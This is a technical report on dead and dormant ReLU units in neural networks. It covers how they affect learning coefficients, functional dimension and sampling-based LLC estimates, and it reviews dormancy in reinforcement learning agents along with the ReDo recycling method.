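An analytic function that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere. K in the previous example is zero for negative t and positive for positive t, so it is not analytic. The same argument rules out dead units in any network with an analytic activation, such as GELU or Swish, because if K did not depend on a unit's weights in some small region, it would not depend on them anywhere.

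Live ReLU units break analyticity more mildly. Suppose the target is ReLU(x), the model is ReLU(x − δ), and x is again uniform on [−1, 1]. Then

K = δ²/2 − δ³/3 for δ > 0, and K = δ²/2 + |δ|³/6 for δ < 0.

The cubic terms do not match, so K has no power series at zero. Still, near zero K lies between δ²/4 and δ², so the volume of settings with K < ε shrinks like √ε. The exponent, 1/2, matches the count. All the values in the table rest on such volume comparisons, which do not require Watanabe's theorems. Those theorems link λ to the free energy, and for ReLU networks that link must be justified separately.

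### A bound for deep ReLU networks

Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, supply one direction of that link. They assume that a ReLU network of some fixed size, the true network, generates the data with Gaussian noise, and that the learner uses a larger ReLU network with at least as many layers and units. They prove that the average free energy is at most

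n·S + λ_ReLU·log n + C,

where S is the entropy of the noise and C is a constant. If the inputs are bounded, or never negative, λ_ReLU is half the number of parameters in the true network. For inputs of other kinds it has an extra term, which is half the number of surplus units in the first hidden layer multiplied by the width of the next layer in the true network.

The proof builds the true network inside the larger one. Some units receive the true weights, and every surplus unit receives negative incoming weights and a negative bias. From the second hidden layer on, where inputs are never negative, a surplus unit outputs zero for any data, so its outgoing weights can take any value. Surplus layers receive weights close to the identity matrix and positive biases. The biases keep the main units in these layers on the linear half of the ReLU, so the units pass their input along. The final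 layer subtracts the biases.

Nagayasu and Watanabe then let the copied weights vary by up to 1/√n and the surplus weights range over intervals of fixed size. Because ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, the output error on an input x is at most a constant times (‖x‖ + 1)/√n, and K is at most a constant divided by n. All these settings therefore fit the data almost equally well. Their combined support is at least proportional to their volume, which is proportional to n^(−p/2), where p is the number of weights confined to within 1/√n. Including the remaining settings can only add support and lower the free energy, so λ_ReLU = p/2 is an upper bound on the learning coefficient. The argument doesn't require differentiating the network or expanding it in a power series, so it works despite the kink in the ReLU.

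The first hidden layer needs the extra term because raw inputs can be negative or arbitrarily large, so negative weights there don't guarantee that a unit outputs zero. The proof instead keeps the outgoing weights of that layer's surplus units within 1/√n of zero. In the terms used above, it treats these units as recycled, not dead.

Suppose the true network has 60 hidden units and the learner has 100, with ten inputs and one output as before. The true network has 60·11 + 61 = 721 parameters. The bound is 360.5 for bounded inputs and 380.5 in general, where the 40 surplus units each cost another half. (The paper's text describes the general formula as half the number of parameters in the true network. The description fits the formula for bounded inputs.)

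The count from the table gives 330.5 with 40 dead units and 350.5 with 40 recycled ones, so both bounds are too high by exactly 30. They are too high because the proof keeps all 721 true parameters close to their values, although the weights of each of the 60 true units could move freely along a rescaling direction. This adds one half per true unit to each bound.

For some unbounded inputs, the value can be even lower than 350.5. A unit with w = 0 and b = −1 never fires. If x follows a standard normal distribution, a small nonzero w makes the unit fire with probability roughly exp(−1/(2‖w‖²)). At a tolerance of ε, the incoming weights can therefore range over a ball whose radius shrinks only like 1/√(log 1/ε). This is slower than any power of ε, so the unit adds nothing to the exponent, even though almost every small change to w makes it fire on some inputs.

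When the inputs are bounded, the bound does not depend on the size of the learner's network, so a model with 10,000 hidden units would also have a bound of 360.5. But the theorem concerns a Bayesian learner that averages over every setting of the weights, and it guarantees only that the settings with switched-off units have enough volume to keep the free energy low. It gives no bound on λ at the setting that gradient descent reaches.

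### Surplus units with smooth activations

With an analytic activation, surplus units always add to the learning coefficient. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) bounds how much they add in networks with one hidden layer and no biases, at points where the surplus units' incoming and outgoing weights are all zero.

Near such a point, a unit's output is a power series in its incoming weights. For Swish, the series has terms of order 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on. To compute the bound, which Kurumadani describes as a shopping problem, one selects from the independent functions that the surplus units can produce, starting with those that appear at the lowest order in the series. Each selected function adds one half to λ. The number of surplus outgoing weights limits how many functions one can select, and the number of surplus incoming weights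 limits the sum of their orders. One can also select a fraction of a function, which adds the same fraction of one half.

Forty surplus Swish units with ten inputs and one output have 40 outgoing and 400 incoming weights. The bound on how much they raise λ comes from counting Taylor terms from the lowest degree up, with at most one term per outgoing weight and a total degree no larger than the number of incoming weights. Each term counted adds 1/2 to the bound. There are ten terms of degree 1 and 55 of degree 2, so the first 40 terms have a total degree of only 70, and λ rises by at most 20. This matches the figure for 40 recycled ReLU units. With a single input, there are only 40 incoming weights and one term at each degree in the Swish expansion. The first six terms have a total degree of 31, and the remaining 9 covers three quarters of the next term, which has degree 12. The forty units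 then add at most 6.75/2 = 3.375. When their incoming weights are near zero, nearly all the units produce mixtures of the same few curves, so extra units hardly enlarge what the network can do.

A single surplus Swish unit with one input adds exactly 1/2 to the learning coefficient, with multiplicity 2, as q²w² does where its flat directions cross. A single surplus ReLU unit with a bias and bounded inputs adds 0 at the same point, because the unit is dead at some nearby parameter settings.

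### Functional dimension

The functional dimension is a measure based on the independent functions counted at the start. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) define it in *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks*. They evaluate a network on a finite batch of inputs, differentiate every output with respect to every weight, and take the rank of the resulting matrix. The functional dimension is the largest rank that any batch gives. It is the number of independent ways that small changes to the weights can change the network's function.

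Rescaling puts a ceiling on it. For layers of widths n₀, n₁, …, nₘ, the functional dimension is at most

nₘ + n₀n₁ + n₁n₂ + … + nₘ₋₁nₘ.

The network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output has a functional dimension of 1 + 1,000 + 100 = 1,101, which is twice its λ of 550.5. On inputs from a bounded region, the functional dimension is 661 for the network with 40 dead units and 701 for the one with 40 recycled units. Each is also twice the network's λ.

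Grigsby and colleagues prove that a network with a dead unit never reaches the ceiling. The derivatives with respect to the dead unit's weights are all zero, and the remaining columns of the matrix are those of a network without that unit, so the smaller network's lower ceiling applies. They call a dead unit "stably unactivated" and define it more strictly than this report does, requiring it to stay off for every possible input, even after small changes to the weights. A unit in the first hidden layer can never meet that condition, because any nonzero w makes it fire on some inputs far enough from the origin. The theorem therefore applies only to later layers, though the same argument about the columns works for first-layer units if the inputs are bounded.

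Grigsby and colleagues also give a lower bound on how often such units occur at random. If every weight and bias is drawn from a distribution symmetric around zero, a unit with k inputs from the layer below has all negative weights and a negative bias with probability 1/2^(k+1). Any such unit in the second layer or later is dead. The probability of at least one dead unit is therefore at least about 4% for ten layers of ten units, but for twenty layers of twenty the lower bound is less than 0.02%. The bound is extremely weak, as they acknowledge. It counts only units that no input could activate, whereas Rister and Rubin's analysis suggests that in very deep random networks about half the units in late layers are off for all the data.

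A finite training set lowers the rank further. With one output and 500 examples, the rank cannot exceed 500, which is below the 661 of the network with 40 dead units. With so few examples, 40 dead units might not change the rank at all, although they change λ for the full distribution by 220.

A unit can also be useless without being dead. Grigsby and colleagues give the example of a network with one input, two hidden units and a ReLU on the output. With suitable numbers it computes

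ReLU(−ReLU(−x − 1) + ReLU(x − 1) − 1).

The first hidden unit fires whenever x is below −1, but it doesn't affect the output. At x = −3, for example, it outputs 2 and the output unit's pre-activation is −3. Without it the pre-activation would be −1, and the output ReLU turns both values into zero. The network equals ReLU(x − 2), and small changes to the weights can only move its bend or change its slope. Its functional dimension is therefore 2, and λ is 1 if the inputs extend to both sides of 2. When both hidden units affect the output and the output ReLU stays on, the functional dimension is 5 and λ is 2.5.

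Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, list ways besides rescaling that deep networks acquire flat directions. For example, if two units in neighbouring layers are never active on the same input, small changes to the weight between them don't affect the output. Both units may be live, so a count of units that never fire would miss this case. When they estimated functional dimension at random starting weights, networks without these extra flat directions became rarer with depth and more common as the width and the number of inputs grew together. In a deep, narrow network, the sum of (d + m)/2 over the live units is therefore best treated as an upper bound on half the functional dimension.

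There is some reason to treat functional dimension as a measure of capacity in its own right. *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension* (2024) proves that it is a lower bound on a local version of the VC dimension, a classical measure of how many inputs a class of models can label in every possible way. But functional dimension reflects only first-order changes, so it can differ from λ in how it counts surplus units that are active.

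### Switched-off units and duplicates

When a network has more units than its target needs, a surplus unit does not have to be off. It can share the activation boundary of another unit and take over part of its work. The simplest case has no biases and fixed outgoing weights of 1. Let the target be ReLU(x), the model ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x), and x uniform on [−1, 1]. If both weights are positive,

K = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)²/6,

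so every split with w₁ + w₂ = 1 is perfect. At the ends of this line one unit has a weight of zero and does nothing. Yet λ is 1/2 at the ends and in the middle alike, so the exponent gives no reason to prefer a switched-off unit to a shared job.

A duplicate live unit raises λ because the boundaries can move. Suppose two live units have one output each, the same boundary, and outgoing weights that add up to the right total. Transferring outgoing weight from one unit to the other doesn't change the output, so that direction is flat. Moving the two boundaries apart, in proportions that cancel to first order, leaves the output correct except in the gap between them. If the boundaries are δ apart, the error in the gap and the gap's width are both of order δ, so K grows like δ³. A boundary in d dimensions can move in d independent ways, so the duplicate unit adds d/3 to λ.

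The functional dimension does not reflect this contribution to λ, because to first order a duplicate adds no new functions, just like a dead unit. With 60 distinct units and 40 duplicates, each paired with a different original, the example network has a functional dimension of 661, the same as with 40 dead units. But λ is 330.5 + 40·10/3, or about 463.8. Each duplicate adds 10/3 because its boundary has to stay aligned with the original's, and the loss grows cubically with any misalignment.

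With a lot of data, a Bayesian posterior will put much more weight on parameter settings in which the surplus units are dead. At n = 10,000, a duplicate unit with ten inputs adds about 31 to the free energy, a unit with outgoing weights near zero adds about 4.6, and a dead unit adds nothing that grows with n. With a single input, however, a duplicate adds 1/3 to λ, which is less than the 1/2 added by a unit with an outgoing weight near zero.

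Units in the first hidden layer can be dead mainly because the inputs lie in a bounded region. If the inputs covered the whole space, with enough probability mass far from the origin, every unit with a nonzero w would fire on some of them, and any extra unit would have to duplicate another or have outgoing weights near zero. A bounded input region adds a new set of perfect solutions, in which the unit's boundary lies outside the region and the unit is active only on the side away from the data.

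That set can be small, but λ does not depend on its size. Suppose the ten inputs each range over [−1, 1] and the prior on w and b is standard normal. A unit is dead if b is below minus the sum of the absolute weights, which has a prior probability of about six in a million. Restricting the unit to these settings adds about 12 to the free energy, whereas holding one outgoing weight near zero adds 4.6 at n = 10,000. The first amount is fixed and the second grows with log n, but the number of samples would have to reach the billions before the dead settings had the lower free energy. Until then, most of the surplus units in a typical posterior sample would still fire, with outgoing weights too small to matter.

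## What measured learning coefficients show when units are silent

The learning coefficient λ falls by a fixed amount when a unit dies, but nobody can compute λ exactly for a trained ReLU network of ordinary size. Researchers estimate it by sampling, and the estimate declines smoothly as a unit fires on fewer inputs. A unit that still fires on one input in 10,000 can add so little to the estimate that the unit looks dead.

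### How the estimator works

Lau and colleagues start from the trained weights w₀ and measure how much the loss rises when the weights move around at random nearby. At each step they draw a small batch of data, compute the gradient of its average loss, and change the weights by

Δw = (η/2)·[−nβ·∇L_batch(w) + γ·(w₀ − w)] + noise,

where η is the step size and the noise is Gaussian with variance η for each weight. The gradient term lowers the loss, the noise spreads the weights out, and the γ term pulls them back towards w₀. The factor β is usually 1/log n, which tolerates somewhat higher losses than an ordinary Bayesian posterior would. This procedure is a form of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Over a long run, the weights visit each setting roughly in proportion to

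exp(−nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w₀‖²).

Lau and colleagues discard the early steps, average the loss over the rest, and compute the estimated LLC as

λ̂ = nβ·(average loss − loss at w₀).

If we ignore the pull, the sampler weights settings with a loss gap of ε by exp(−nβε). When the multiplicity is 1, the volume of settings with a gap below ε is proportional to ε^λ, so the volume with a gap close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The average gap under the sampler's weights is then λ/(nβ), which is why multiplying it by nβ gives λ. With 50,000 samples, nβ is about 4,621, so one unit of λ corresponds to a rise of only about 0.0002 in the loss.

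Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, which have no activation function and whose λ is known. Their estimates were close to the known values for networks of up to 100 million parameters. The exact λ is not known for large ReLU networks. On a small ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, they compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses the full dataset at every step and corrects its numerical errors. The two samplers gave similar estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, so batch noise had little effect. However, both are designed to sample from the same distribution, so their agreement does not show that either estimate equals the exact λ.

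### How the estimate fades

Suppose that moving a single weight by u raises the loss by ½au², where a is the curvature. The sampler then draws u from a normal distribution with variance 1/(nβa + γ). The average rise in the loss is ½a times this variance, so the direction contributes

½·nβa/(nβa + γ)

to λ̂. The exact contribution is ½ for any positive a, and the formula approaches ½ only when nβa is much larger than γ.

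If the loss is half the squared error, the curvature a along a unit's outgoing weight is the unit's average squared activation. A unit that outputs 1 on a fraction p of the inputs and 0 on the rest has a = p. The table gives the contribution of its outgoing weight under three sampler settings.

| Fraction of inputs, p | Exact λ | nβ = 4,621, γ = 1 | nβ = 4,621, γ = 100 | nβ = 1,000, γ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
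| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| 0 (dead) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The contribution reaches half its full value at p = γ/(nβ). With 50,000 training examples, the neuron must fire on about 1,080 of them to reach that point when γ = 100, but only 11 when γ = 1. Published values of γ vary at least this much. Lau and colleagues use γ = 1 in some experiments and 100 in others, and *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) uses 1 and 5.

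The curvature along the incoming weights also shrinks with p, so their contribution to the estimate shrinks along with that of the outgoing weight. A live unit with ten inputs and one output adds 5.5 to the exact λ, but only 1.7 to the estimate at γ = 100 if its eleven constrained directions all have a curvature of about 0.01.

A unit that fires often can also have low curvature. One that fires on every input with strength 0.1 has a = 0.01, the same as a unit that fires on 1% of inputs with strength 1. In a classifier, the curvature also depends on how confident the network is. With cross-entropy loss and a probability of 0.999 on the correct class, the curvature of the loss in the output is only about 0.001. A unit that fires on every input with strength 1 then contributes about 0.02 at γ = 100. So the estimate can fall during training because the classifier becomes more confident, even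 if every unit stays live.

Short sampling runs add another cutoff, because the weights start at w₀ and take longest to spread out in directions of low curvature. After t steps, a direction of curvature a has reached only a fraction 1 − exp(−(nβa + γ)ηt) of its final contribution. Lau and colleagues sampled ResNet-18 for 3,000 steps with η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ and γ = 1. With nβ = 4,621, a direction of curvature 1 would contribute about 0.47 in such a run, but one of curvature 0.01 would contribute only 0.014, compared with the table's 0.49 for a long run. Lau and colleagues warn that a loss still rising slowly can mean a serious underestimate, and rarely active units would produce such a rise.

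The essay *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* argues more generally that λ̂ measures degeneracy at a finite scale, not the exponent of a singularity. Its example is a network with one input and 128 tanh units that learns to output zero. The exact λ is 64, but the functions the network can easily produce are mixtures of a few smooth curves, and each further curve has an exponentially smaller effect on the loss. The estimate therefore grows roughly as the square of log n and would reach 64 only with an astronomically large dataset. The essay still regards λ̂ as a sound measure of effective degeneracy. ReLU units that rarely activate are a milder case of the same problem, because the data needed to detect one grows only as 1/p, up to a logarithmic factor.

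Repeating the estimate with a smaller γ could in principle distinguish a rare unit from a dead one. The rare unit's contribution would rise, as it does between the columns of the table, while the dead unit's would stay at zero. But the weaker pull also makes it easier for the sampler to revive the dead unit.

### What dead units can do to the sampler

A dead unit's weights have no loss gradient, so only the noise and the pull toward their starting values act on them. Each weight eventually spreads around that value with a standard deviation of 1/√γ, which is 0.1 at γ = 100 and 1 at γ = 1. The unit with w = 1, b = −2 and inputs between 0 and 1 starts with a pre-activation of at most −1. At γ = 100 it has practically no chance of firing. At γ = 1 the noise would lift its pre-activation at x = 1 above zero about a quarter of the time, ignoring any effect of the loss once the unit fires.

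Wide layers make revival easier because small changes in many weights add up. With 512 inputs of size 1, the pre-activation spreads by about 2.3 even at γ = 100. If the revived unit has a sizeable outgoing weight, it disturbs the output and raises the average loss, so a dead unit can increase λ̂ even though it adds nothing to λ. This is an inference from the update rule, not a reported measurement.

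Samplers with adaptive steps carry a different risk, because they can greatly enlarge the random steps in a dead unit's weights. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers on deep linear networks and found that SGLD with RMSProp scaling worked best. This sampler divides each weight's step by a running measure of that weight's recent gradients and scales the noise to match. A dead unit's gradients are zero, so the divisor can shrink to the small constant added to prevent division by zero. If that constant is 0.01, the random steps are ten times as large as in plain SGLD, and if it is 10⁻⁸, they are 10,000 times as large.

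This too is an inference, and the size of the effect depends on the implementation. If the running measure includes the pull towards w₀, for example, the divisor grows again as soon as the weight moves. A mild case could pass unnoticed, but a severe one would probably be obvious, because Hitchcock and Hoogland found that the RMSProp version gives estimates far above the theoretical maximum when its steps are too large. Their benchmark doesn't settle the matter, since it used deep linear networks, which contain no dead ReLUs. It does show that degeneracy affects samplers differently, because plain SGLD underestimated the learning coefficient at the most degenerate solutions, while the adaptive samplers overestimated it at less degenerate ones.

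Measuring one dead unit in isolation would also be hard. Its true contribution is zero, and the estimator multiplies every error in the loss by nβ, so noise alone could produce a negative estimate, even though the true λ cannot be negative. At nβ = 4,621, an error of 0.0001 changes the estimate by 0.46. Lau and colleagues also trace negative estimates to runs that drift into regions of lower loss than the starting point.

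Shirodkar (2026), in *Measuring Dead Directions*, objects that the sampling estimator gives a single number without tracing it to particular parts of the network, and proposes a method that does not use sampling. It moves the weights a distance t from the trained network along a suspected dead direction and measures how strongly the network's predictions respond to further movement. If the response grows as t^(2(k−1)), the direction has order k and a coefficient of 1/(2k). A GELU or ReLU unit whose incoming and outgoing weights have both shrunk to zero has order 2, which gives a coefficient of 1/4. If there is no response, the method classes the direction as a symmetry of the architecture. A ReLU unit that is dead by a clear margin would presumably fall into this class too, since the predictions don't change until the movement revives it. Telling such a unit apart from a symmetry would still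 require recording its activations.

### Low estimates in image classifiers

Silent units are one obvious possible explanation for some very low published estimates. Lau and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units, and about 1.9 million parameters, to classify handwritten digits, and their estimates were around 1,000. By the exact count, a single live unit in the second hidden layer would add about 500, so the whole estimate equals the contribution of about two such units. The comparison is crude because the exact count assumes a regression loss and inputs that fill a region of space. The sampler also ran for only 400 steps, at γ = 100, on a network that fitted its training data almost perfectly, and those conditions would produce a low estimate even if all the units were live.

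The ResNet-18 experiments are more suggestive. Lau and colleagues varied the learning rate, batch size and momentum while training on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were associated with lower LLC estimates and better test accuracy, which they interpret as a preference for simpler networks. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches also leave more inactive units in ResNet-18. Stronger regularisation lowered the estimates in the first study and increased the number of inactive units in the second. Dead units may therefore account for part of the drop in the estimates, but neither study measured both quantities in the same networks. Counting the inactive units at the checkpoints where the LLC was estimated would test this with little extra computation.

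### Modular addition

The question of dead units came up early in work on these estimates. In October 2023, a team at a hackathon in Melbourne estimated the learning coefficient of networks that had learned to add two numbers modulo a prime. Each network had one hidden layer of between about 500 and 8,000 units. The estimates grew in proportion to the prime, at about eight times its value, while the team's theoretical minimum was four times its value. For the prime 53, the estimate was about 420 and the minimum about 210.

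For comparison, the team trained the same kind of network on random operations, which it could only memorise. The estimated learning coefficients for these networks grew roughly as the square of the modulus and, for small moduli, nearly equalled the number of training examples. The estimates therefore clearly distinguished networks that had learned a rule from those that had memorised the examples.

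Silent units cannot explain why the estimates for addition were twice the minimum, because silence lowers λ. The team suggested that the sampled solutions used at least two circuits, separate groups of weights that each perform the addition. The team's trained networks contained at least four. But the number of circuits hardly affected the estimates, which at 53 stayed within about 10% of one another as the number varied from four to seven.

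Silent units are more relevant to another result: the largest networks had more than three times as many parameters as the smallest, but their estimates were only slightly higher. Dead extra units would have this effect, and live units that duplicate one another might too. A commenter asked the team how many of the singular dimensions came from neurons that were dead or active on only a tiny fraction of the training set. The published results don't answer this because they include counts of circuits but not of active units. Counting active units would be easy because there are only 2,809 pairs of numbers modulo 53 to run the network on.

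### A gridworld agent whose estimate fell

The same ambiguity affects a more recent result. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the free energy formula to reinforcement learning in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They replaced the loss with the regret, which is the best achievable expected return minus the agent's own. They predict that training moves in stages from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret.

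Elliott and colleagues tested this on a simulated mouse looking for cheese in an 11 × 11 grid. In 40% of training episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The agent was a convolutional network with ReLU units, trained with Adam. In a typical run its behaviour passed through three phases, and they estimated the LLC in each phase for 25 separately trained agents.

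| Phase | Behaviour | Mean estimate | Standard deviation across estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The estimated learning coefficient rose sharply at each transition as the regret fell. These rises fit the prediction well, and units falling silent cannot have caused them. Elliott and colleagues tested for a linear relation between the estimate and the regret across the phases and rejected it, so the estimate is not just the regret in another form.

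During phase 3, however, the estimate drifted downwards in every run although the policy barely changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to training finding simpler representations of the same policy. They report that the overall size of the weights rose steadily, but they give no measure of unit activity. The decline might therefore have occurred because the live units reorganised their computation, or only because some units fell silent.

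The second possibility is plausible. Units that fall silent under Adam rarely recover, at least in the image classifier that Dufort-Labbé and colleagues studied. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the share of dormant units rises steadily in agents trained with a different algorithm, deep Q-learning. The decline was also gradual, as the curvature formula predicts for units that fire less and less often. Elliott and colleagues used nβ = 1,000 and γ = 200, the settings in the last column of the earlier table. If the formula carries over to their adaptive sampler, a unit that still fired on 1% of states would contribute almost nothing.

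A third explanation is that the network's outputs grew, which pushes its action probabilities closer to certainty. If the better of two actions leads by 5 on the output scale, the agent errs about 0.7% of the time. If it leads by 7, the agent errs about 0.09% of the time, and small changes to the outputs affect the regret about seven times less. The estimate would then fall even if the policy looked the same, every unit stayed live and the representation became no simpler. The growing weights are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

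Counting dead units would be straightforward here because the environment has only 14,520 states. Running a checkpoint on all of them would show exactly which units never fire and how often the others do. The 256-unit layer directly after the convolutional layers is a good place to start. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) cites work by Sokar and Castro that found the dormant units of reinforcement learning agents in the corresponding layer.

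A rising count of silent units would not be enough to explain the decline, since the live units could also have reorganised. To separate these effects, one could pick the units that are live at both the start and the end of phase 3 and sample only their weights, holding all other weights fixed. Elliott and colleagues propose such restricted estimates for individual layers. If the estimate for these units fell about as much as the full estimate, silence would not explain the decline, but if it stayed level while other units died, silence would be the better explanation.

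The reverse test starts from an early phase 3 checkpoint and deletes the units that later die. If the policy is preserved and the estimate drops immediately to its later level, losing those units is enough to explain the decline. Both tests should first rescale the network's outputs so that the agent is equally confident at the checkpoints being compared. Otherwise, growing confidence could lower the estimate and be mistaken for either of the other explanations.

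## The dormant neuron phenomenon in deep reinforcement learning

In many reinforcement learning agents, the share of dormant units grows throughout training. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues described this growth in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and traced it mainly to training targets that keep changing. Their remedy, ReDo, periodically recycles dormant units. Later studies dispute the measure more than the phenomenon, because a unit's average activation may not show whether it is still learning.

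### Targets that move

A reinforcement learning agent acts in an environment and learns from the rewards it receives. In value-based methods, a network Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward that follows from taking action a in state s, with each later reward discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1. DQN, the agent on which most modern value-based agents build, plays Atari video games in this way. It stores each step it takes in a replay buffer, draws old steps from the buffer, and moves Q(s, a) towards the target

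r + γ·max Q̄(s′, a′).

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the next actions a′, and Q̄ is an older copy of the network that DQN updates periodically.

The network therefore learns from targets that it partly computes itself. With a reward of 1, γ = 0.99 and an estimated best next value of 10, the target is 10.9. If a refreshed copy of the network estimates the next value at 12, the target for the same stored step becomes 12.88. The inputs also change, because an agent that plays better reaches new states.

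The replay ratio is the number of gradient updates per environment step. DQN's default is 0.25, or one update for every four steps. A higher ratio should let an agent learn more from the same experience, but in practice performance often collapses.

### The dormancy score

For unit i in a layer of H units, with activation hᵢ(x) on input x, the score is

sᵢ = average of |hᵢ(x)| / [(1/H)·Σₖ average of |hₖ(x)|],

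where the averages run over the inputs. The unit is τ-dormant if sᵢ ≤ τ. In a layer of four units, the scores might come out as follows.

| Unit | Average activation | Score | Score if unit 1's average rises to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 1.85 | 0.925 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The layer's average is 2 in the first case and 4 in the second. (The scores sum to the number of units, not to 1 as the paper states.) At τ = 0.1, only unit 4 is dormant in the first case. When unit 1 becomes more active, unit 3 counts as dormant too, although its own activation has not changed. The score also does not reflect how a unit's activation is distributed across inputs, so unit 3 would score the same whether it output 0.3 on every input or 30 on one input in a hundred and 0 on the rest.

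At τ = 0, a unit must output zero on every state in the sample to count as dormant, which is close to the definition of a dead unit. But Sokar and colleagues estimate scores from only 64 states, and a unit that fires on one state in 1,000 has a 94% chance of outputting zero on all of them. They found about the same share of dormant units with batches of 32 to 1,024 states. Even with 1,024 states, however, a unit that fires on one state in 10,000 would output zero on the whole batch about 90% of the time. A count at τ = 0 is therefore an upper limit on the number of dead units.

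### What makes dormancy grow

Sokar and colleagues first tracked DQN agents on Atari games, with five runs per game and τ = 0. The percentage of dormant units rose steadily throughout training. It also rose in DrQ(ε), a value-based agent designed to learn from little experience, and in SAC, an agent for continuous control that trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate their value.

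To find the cause, they used image classification, where they could change the targets while holding the inputs fixed. They trained a small convolutional network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for 100 passes through the data. With the correct labels throughout, the number of dormant units fell over time. When they reshuffled the labels every 20 passes, the number rose, with a sharp jump at each reshuffle.

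The jumps fit the earlier account of overshooting steps. A reshuffle makes most of the network's answers wrong at once, so the gradients become large again, and this network used momentum of 0.9. But the experiment did not test that mechanism directly.

A second comparison used offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent trains on a fixed collection of recorded play. Dormancy still grew, so its growth does not require new data from a changing agent. When the network instead learned fixed random targets on the same data, the number of dormant units fell. Sokar and colleagues conclude that moving targets are the main source of dormancy. The offline comparison isolates the effect of moving targets less well than the one with CIFAR-10, because random targets differ from ordinary ones in more than being fixed. It also doesn't rule out that shifting inputs add to dormancy in online training.

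Dormant units seldom recovered. For DQN's last hidden layer, Sokar and colleagues compared the currently dormant units with those dormant earlier, using the overlap coefficient, which is the number of units in both sets divided by the size of the smaller set. If units 2, 3, 4 and 5 are dormant now and units 1, 2 and 3 were dormant before, the coefficient is 2/3. The coefficient rose during training, but this is only moderately strong evidence that units stay dormant, since a historical set that accumulates units will overlap more with almost any current set.

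Pruning gives firmer evidence. Permanently removing every unit found dormant during training did not reduce DQN's performance. Removing a dead unit cannot immediately change the network's output, but this result also shows that the agent did not need the units later in training. Pruning SAC's dormant units every 200,000 steps did not reduce its performance either.

Dormancy rose with the number of updates on the same experience, across replay ratios of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, and the higher levels coincided with worse play. Some of this reflects a learning rate that is too high for so many updates. At a replay ratio of 1, cutting the learning rate to a quarter of its value reduced dormancy and improved performance, but the share of dormant units remained high. Layers two or four times as wide had a similar percentage of dormant units, so they had more dormant units and more active ones. Switching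 to a leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.01 reduced dormancy only slightly.

Sokar and colleagues also tested whether a network with many dormant units could learn something new. They took a DQN network trained at a replay ratio of 1 and trained it to copy the outputs of a better agent. Its performance got worse, while a freshly initialised network kept improving. The two networks differed in all their weights, however, so this comparison alone cannot establish that dormancy causes lost plasticity.

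### Recycling dormant units

ReDo, short for "recycling dormant neurons", adds a periodic check to ordinary training. For DQN, it computes each hidden unit's score from a small batch every 1,000 steps. If a unit's score is at or below τ, ReDo redraws its incoming weights from the initialization distribution and sets its outgoing weights to zero. Sokar and colleagues used τ = 0.025 for DQN's default replay ratio and 0.1 in most other experiments.

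Recycling a dead unit leaves the network's function unchanged. Before recycling, its contribution is

q·ReLU(w·x + b) = q·0 = 0,

because the unit never fires. Afterwards it is

0·ReLU(w′·x + b′) = 0,

because the outgoing weight is zero, even if the new incoming weights make the unit fire. The unit can now learn, since the gradient for its outgoing weight is no longer zero. (The local learning coefficient does change, rising by m/2 for a unit with m outgoing weights.) Random outgoing weights would change the output at once, and in a test on five games they gave worse results than zeros.

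With a positive threshold, recycling can slightly change the network's function. If unit 3 in the table fires with strength 30 on one input in a hundred, recycling it at a score of 0.075 removes its whole contribution on those inputs. The same can happen at τ = 0 if the batch contains none of the states on which the unit fires.

Sokar and colleagues evaluated ReDo on 17 Atari games, with five runs per game, and reported the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores. Plain DQN's performance collapsed as the replay ratio rose from 0.25 to 2, but DQN with ReDo benefited from the extra updates. The same pattern held with a deeper residual network, with three-step return targets, and for DrQ(ε) on 26 games. At a replay ratio of 1, ReDo also outperformed weight decay and periodically resetting a whole late layer.

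With the number of gradient updates held constant, raising the replay ratio from 0.25 to 1 cut the number of game frames to a quarter. ReDo still came close to the performance at 0.25, while plain DQN's performance dropped. Even a DQN four times as wide did much worse than ReDo at the normal width.

The benefit of recycling depends on which units are chosen. In one test, Sokar and colleagues recycled a preset share of units every 1,000 steps, starting at 10% and falling to zero. Performance collapsed when they chose units at random or chose the most active ones, but not when they chose those with the lowest scores. So the benefit does not come simply from adding fresh weights to the network.

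ReDo is less useful when the network has spare capacity. It did not clearly improve SAC on four simulated robot tasks at the standard width of 256 units per layer, though weight decay and full resets usually made SAC worse. With half as many units, the average return on a four-legged robot task was 3,964 without ReDo and 4,472 with it, but the reported variation was 953 and 648 respectively, so the gain is uncertain.

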